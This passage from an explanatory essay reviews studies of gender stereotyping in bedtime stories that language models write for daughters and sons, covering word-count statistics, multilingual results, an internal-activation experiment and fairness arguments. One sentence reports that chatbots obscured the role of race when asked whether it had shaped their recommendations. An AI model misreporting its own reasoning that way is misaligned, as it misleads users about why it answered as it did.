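The correlations are low, at 0.15 between "flower" and daughters and 0.08 between "dragon" and sons, but even low correlations can mean a noticeable difference. If a word appears in a tenth of all stories, a correlation of 0.15 with daughters would mean it appears in about 16 percent of their stories and 7 percent of the others. A correlation of 0.08 with sons would mean about 13 percent of their stories and 8 percent of the others. The parent's background had a much larger effect, with a correlation of 0.87 between "desert" and Middle Eastern parents.

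In GPT-4o's stories, the word most typical of daughters was "princess", followed by "Lily". Lily was also among the most typical words for daughters in the other two models, so the name, which turned up in Masoudian's sample stories, seems to be a common choice. Princesses may explain why 7.8 percent of daughters' stories had a wealthy setting, compared with 3.4 percent of sons'. Daughters' stories were more often set somewhere magical (20 percent against 15) and less often in the mountains (19 percent against 24).

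Stories for a daughter also resembled each other more, with an average similarity of 52 percent, compared with 48 percent for stories for a son or a "child". Rooein and colleagues treat this difference as minimal, but stories for a daughter were the most alike in all three models.

### Guessing the child from the story

Rooein and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from a story's text whether the request had contained the word "daughter," "son" or "child." It was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for always choosing the most common answer. With GPT-4o's stories alone, it was right 66 percent of the time.

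The hero's sex alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that stories for girls and boys differ throughout. The paper mentions deleting only the words "girl", "boy" and "child" beforehand, which leaves "princess", "Lily" and perhaps "she". Suppose the stories were identical except that every daughter's story had a heroine, every son's story had a male hero, and the stories for a "child" were split evenly between the two. A program that guessed "daughter" for every heroine and "son" for every male hero would be right about all the daughters and sons and wrong about every "child", for an accuracy of 67 percent.

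A stricter test would also delete names, pronouns and family words, as Lewis and colleagues did when they scored the content of published books.

### The same request in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Each request was for a bedtime story of 300 to 500 words that conveys positive values and is suitable for a six-year-old. The 2,916 requests covered every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parental roles and three words for the child (girl, boy or child). Native speakers translated the request template. Three fairly small models each wrote five stories per request in each language, 349,920 in total.

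Another model listed the adjectives that describe each main character and the keywords for the setting. Two annotators checked 800 stories, 100 per language, and found that the text at least partly supported about 86 percent of the listed items. They used translation tools for the languages they didn't know well.

The researchers grouped the adjectives by meaning. Two of the groups, agency and communion, are common in research on stereotypes. Agency includes words about acting and achieving, such as "adventurous", and communion includes words about caring and relating to others, such as "loving". People tend to associate agency with men and communion with women.

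The two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used more communion words in stories for girls in every language. In stories for boys, Qwen used more words about intellect, such as "wise" and "clever", especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama used more words about agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Forests and rivers appeared more often in Qwen's stories for boys, and kitchens and gardens in its stories for girls. The paper charts the differences between the adjective groups but doesn't list the values, so it is hard to compare their size with those in other studies.

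The stories by the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no difference between girls and boys. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it kept repeating stock phrases such as "family values". Similarly, in Masoudian and colleagues' study, the model closest to an even split of male and female words also wrote the worst stories. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model writes too blandly to express a stereotype.

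The adjectives Llama-3.1-8B used for girls and boys also differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but Qwen's didn't. Spelling could explain part of Llama's result. The Spanish word for "curious" is *curioso* for a boy and *curiosa* for a girl, and a program will count these as different traits unless it merges the two forms.

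Llama's pattern of gender differences in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and was sometimes closer to the opposite. Qwen's pattern was much the same in most languages. The Swahili results are the least certain, because only 49 percent of the stories requested in Swahili were recognizably in Swahili (31 percent for Llama-3.1-8B). The researchers excluded the rest, and the remaining stories may not be typical.

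### Counting words for agency and communion

The most detailed measurements are in *Once Upon a Bias*, by four researchers at the University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. Each request named one of 35 countries as the family's origin and one of 12 narrators, such as a mother, uncle or teacher. The researchers requested five stories from each model for every combination, 67,200 in all, and kept 62,873 after discarding refusals, failures and fragments. Some of the requests were artificial, such as one in which an older brother tells a story to "my" child.

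The researchers counted words from published lists for agency, communion and other categories. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they skipped negated words, such as "brave" in "not brave". They compared stories for sons with stories for daughters only when the model, country and narrator were the same.

Their main measure is the log-rate ratio:

G = ln(rate in sons' stories / rate in daughters' stories)

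Here a rate is the number of matching words per 1,000 words of story, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive G means that the words are more common in sons' stories. With logarithms, the difference is the same size whichever group is the baseline. If sons' stories have 8.5 percent more agency words than daughters' stories, then daughters' stories have 7.9 percent fewer than sons', but on the log scale these differences are +0.082 and −0.082.

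| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | G | Sons compared with daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +0.082 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −0.069 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +0.173 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +0.122 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −0.156 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.7 | 31.2 | +0.017 | +1.7% |
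| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.037 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.753 | +112% |

The values of G in the table come from a statistical model that compares stories within each combination of model, country and narrator. To turn G into a percentage, one raises e, about 2.718, to the power G:

- Agency: e^0.082 = 1.085, so sons' stories have 8.5 percent more agency words.
- Communion: e^−0.069 = 0.933, so they have 6.7 percent fewer communion words.

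The researchers combine the two by subtracting one G from the other, which gives 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151. Since e^0.151 is 1.163, the ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3 percent higher in sons' stories than in daughters'. Daughters' stories have about 65 agency words for every 100 communion words, and sons' stories have about 76, so both have more words about caring than about achieving.

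On average, a 150-word story for a son has 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than one for a daughter. A parent comparing two stories couldn't notice so small a difference, but it would add up over years of bedtime stories.

The striking career result rests on very little data. The list has only eight words, which appeared 320 times in more than 62,000 stories, and three of the models never used any of them. Sons' stories also had 19 percent more words for immoral behavior. The counts cover every character, so some of these words may describe villains rather than the hero.

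### How consistent the difference is

The smallest Llama produced too few usable stories for a separate estimate. In each of the other 15 models, the ratio of agency to communion words was higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The difference was statistically significant in all of them except Mistral 7B, where the ratio was about 3 percent higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at about 49 percent.

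Models can reach similar ratios in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for both. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a model put less warmth in boys' stories or less initiative in girls' stories.

When the researchers pooled the models, the difference also had the same direction for every narrator and every country, but its size varied. Agency words were about 16 percent more common for sons when the family came from Iran, but less than 1 percent more common when it came from the Philippines. All the stories were in English, so this variation shows how models respond to a country's name and is weak evidence about stories told in those countries.

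The narrator's gender made little difference to agency and communion, but it mattered for sociability. Stories for sons had 11 percent fewer sociability words than stories for daughters when the narrator was a woman, and 18 percent fewer when the narrator was a man.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the listener's sex from that of the main character's. If a model usually writes about a girl for a daughter, it may use more communion words because it describes heroines that way, whoever is listening. Or it may use more of these words for the same heroine when the listener is a girl. Researchers could separate the two effects by also asking for stories about a boy for a daughter and about a girl for a son. If the main character's sex explained the whole difference, a parent could give a son more stories about caring by asking for a heroine, though that wouldn't show him caring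 boys.

### Whether readers see what the word counts show

Because a character can act boldly without any word from the agency list, three people checked the counts by reading 50 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, from the same model, country and narrator. The readers judged which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family, on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed fairly well on agency, communion, ability and family, with scores between 0.76 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on work was higher, but they could judge it in only 13 pairs.

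The table shows how well their judgments matched the word counts. A rank correlation of 1 means that the pairs fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Quality | Rank correlation between readers and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the result for communion is clearly above zero, so the finding that sons' stories have less communion probably describes something readers can see. The findings about agency and ability hold for the stories' vocabulary, but much less certainly for what happens in them. Career words appeared only twice in the sample, too rarely to test.

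The average difference in agency may still be right despite the low correlation. A story of this length has only about five agency words, so one word more or less can change which of two stories scores higher. Such noise makes single pairs unreliable but mostly cancels out over 60,000 stories. A more direct test would be whether readers who don't know whom a story is for find sons' stories more active on average.

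The researchers also had a language model, GPT Astra-6, judge the 50 pairs by the same criteria. Its agreement with the human readers was only 0.18 to 0.36 on the four qualities other than work, which is a reason for caution about using models to judge stereotypes. The concern applies less to the studies by Rooein and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, which used models for the easier task of listing the traits a story mentions.

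### Changing the child's sex inside the model

A model turns each word of a request into a long list of numbers and updates these numbers in a series of layers. *Once Upon a Bias* tested whether the numbers that encode the child's sex also cause the differences between the stories. The study used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 28 layers whose inner workings researchers can examine.

A simple program could tell from the model's internal numbers at the end of the request whether the story was for a son or a daughter, and was right at least 99.7 percent of the time. The researchers then had the model process a request for a son, replaced the numbers at its last position with those from the matching request for a daughter, and let the model write the story. They also made the reverse swap, and repeated the experiment at three layers. For comparison, they changed the numbers by the same amount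 in a random direction.

The swap had no statistically significant effect in any of the 12 comparisons, which covered both agency and communion. Without any changes, this model's stories for sons had about 9 fewer communion words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters, so a swap that fully turned one kind of request into the other should have added about 9 per 1,000 to sons' stories. The estimated changes were between −0.9 and −0.2, and their margins of error rule out anything close to 9.

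The information about the child's sex may still matter, because the swap changed only the last position of the request at one layer. Each time the model writes a new word, it can still draw on the earlier positions, including the one where the request names the child's sex. Changing all of those positions at once might have a larger effect. Still, the experiment shows that a developer shouldn't expect to remove the difference by editing one easily found spot.

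### Standard bias tests as a guide to bedtime stories

Developers often check models for gender bias with short tests. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether such a test can predict how a model writes stories. They gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). They also asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that job. They used 40 jobs, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

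They calculated three scores for each model on both tasks. The first measures how far the model is from an even split for each job, in either direction. The second measures whether it leans male or female overall, and the third measures how often it follows the stereotype for the job. They ranked seven models, all versions of Llama 2 or Google's Flan-PaLM, by each score.

| Score | Rank correlation between the short test and bedtime stories |
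|---|---|
| Distance from an even split | −0.07 |
| Overall lean toward males | 0.57 |
| Following stereotypes | 0.36 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only seven models, a correlation would have to be about 0.79 to reach significance. The short test may well have some value for predicting a model's overall lean, but the evidence shows that nobody should rely on it. Lum and colleagues also compared the test scores with bias in character sketches for product designers and in exercises for people learning English. In all nine comparisons, the model that was least biased on the short test was different from the one that was least biased on the writing task.

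Even among the longer tasks, the rankings on one barely predicted the rankings on another. The rankings for bedtime stories had an average correlation of only 0.04 with those for character sketches and 0.06 with those for language exercises. GPT-4o's results also varied by task, favoring women in Chen's stories about jobs but males in Masoudian's stories for young children.

Lum and colleagues measured which sex a model gives a child. The experiments with daughters and sons specify the sex in the request and measure what else changes. A short test about accountants seems even less likely to predict whether a model gives girls more flowers. A filter for offensive language wouldn't catch that difference either, since the stories in *Biased Tales* had an average toxicity score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

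### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

Some tailoring to the child's gender is welcome. In Seitz's experiment, girls were more interested in an unfamiliar activity when the hero was a girl, and a parent who writes "my daughter" may want a heroine for that reason. It is harder to say whether the word "daughter" should change anything else in the story.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) considers a related case, in which a chatbot knows only the user's name. One argument it gives against adapting the answer is that a name doesn't reliably reveal who someone is. The argument for it is that answers fitted to a group may suit its members better on average. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested how ChatGPT's answers change with a man's or a woman's name. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of comparisons overall. They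 were most common when users asked for a story, at above 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 and below 1 percent for the other models.

A request for a story for a daughter specifies the child's sex but not her tastes. In the 1983 study of preschoolers, girls on average liked a story best when a female character did something feminine. If a model wrote stories to suit the average girl, they might therefore be more stereotyped, and parents might rate them highly. A girl who would rather hear about dragons would get stories she liked less. If children also learn from stories what girls and boys do, as Seitz's results suggest, even girls who enjoyed the stories could be worse off.

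Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, suggest asking whether the user has signaled that a trait should matter. They studied race rather than gender, and asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighborhoods. A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" presumably wants the chatbot to take race into account. But the models also adjusted their recommendations when a user gave no such signal and only mentioned volunteering for a group that serves Black communities. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the answers, the models tended to obscure its role.

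A request for a bedtime story falls between these two cases. The parent states the child's sex, but perhaps only because "my daughter" is the normal way to refer to her. A model could allow for both possibilities by writing about a girl without basing her character or adventures on her sex. It could also tell the parent what it assumed so that the parent could easily correct it.

*Once Upon a Bias* proposes a rule for such cases. If the request doesn't mention the child's interests, changing the child's sex shouldn't systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. This allows heroines for daughters, and dragons for a girl who loves dragons. The rule is sensible because it applies to the whole set of stories. One story about a princess in a garden is harmless, and the problem arises only if girls keep getting such stories and boys don't.

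By that standard, the evidence of harm is limited so far. More than 98 percent of the stories for each sex contained agency words, and more than 98 percent contained communion words. The researchers themselves say that a shift in vocabulary doesn't establish a restriction. Finding one would require comparing what the heroes do, such as how often a girl solves the problem herself or a boy comforts a friend. The software that Toro Isaza and colleagues used on fairy tales could be a starting point.

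The possible harm to boys deserves as much attention. Stories requested for sons had fewer words for warmth and sociability (communion), and human readers confirmed this difference better than any other. Diekman and Murnen found a similar gap in books recommended as nonsexist.

Parents could avoid some of these differences by asking for a story for "my child". In *Biased Tales*, such stories were about as varied as those for sons, and about as few had a wealthy setting. But this request leaves the hero's sex to the model, and most of the models that Masoudian and colleagues tested used mainly male words when the sex was left open. A parent who wants a heroine without the usual flowers would do better to ask for a girl and name an interest. None of these studies tested whether naming an interest removes the other differences.

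### The missing human storytellers

All of these studies compare a model's stories for girls with its stories for boys. They would also need stories written by people to show amplification, meaning that the difference is larger in the model's stories than in human ones on the same measure. *Once Upon a Bias* acknowledges that its results don't establish amplification.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the ratio of agency to communion words differs between 150-word bedtime stories that parents write for sons and for daughters. It is therefore unclear whether the models' 16.3 percent difference amplifies or reduces the parents' own. To take two hypothetical figures, the models would have reduced the difference if the ratio were 30 percent higher in parents' stories for sons, and amplified it if the ratio were 5 percent higher.

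Published books also contain stereotyped wording, but the existing figures aren't directly comparable with those from the experiments with models. Lewis and colleagues scored how feminine the words in a book are, and Toro Isaza and colleagues compared how prominent different actions are among male and female characters. Neither result can be converted into a ratio of agency to communion words. Both studies also sorted by the sex of the characters, while the experiments with models sort by the sex of the listener.

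A rough baseline would be fairly easy to make. Lewis and colleagues have already used Amazon reviews to estimate which of their 247 books go more often to girls and which to boys. Counting agency and communion words in the two groups of books would show how much their wording differs. The difference would reflect families' choices as well as authors' writing, because parents and children pick books that suit their tastes.

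Researchers could make a closer comparison by giving people the same task as the models. They could randomly assign parents to write a short story for an imaginary daughter or son, with the same length limit and without mentioning that the topic is gender. The Pudding's survey shows that more than a thousand people will take part in such a study. Measuring a difference as small as the models' well would probably take several times as many writers, because each story contains only a few of the relevant words.
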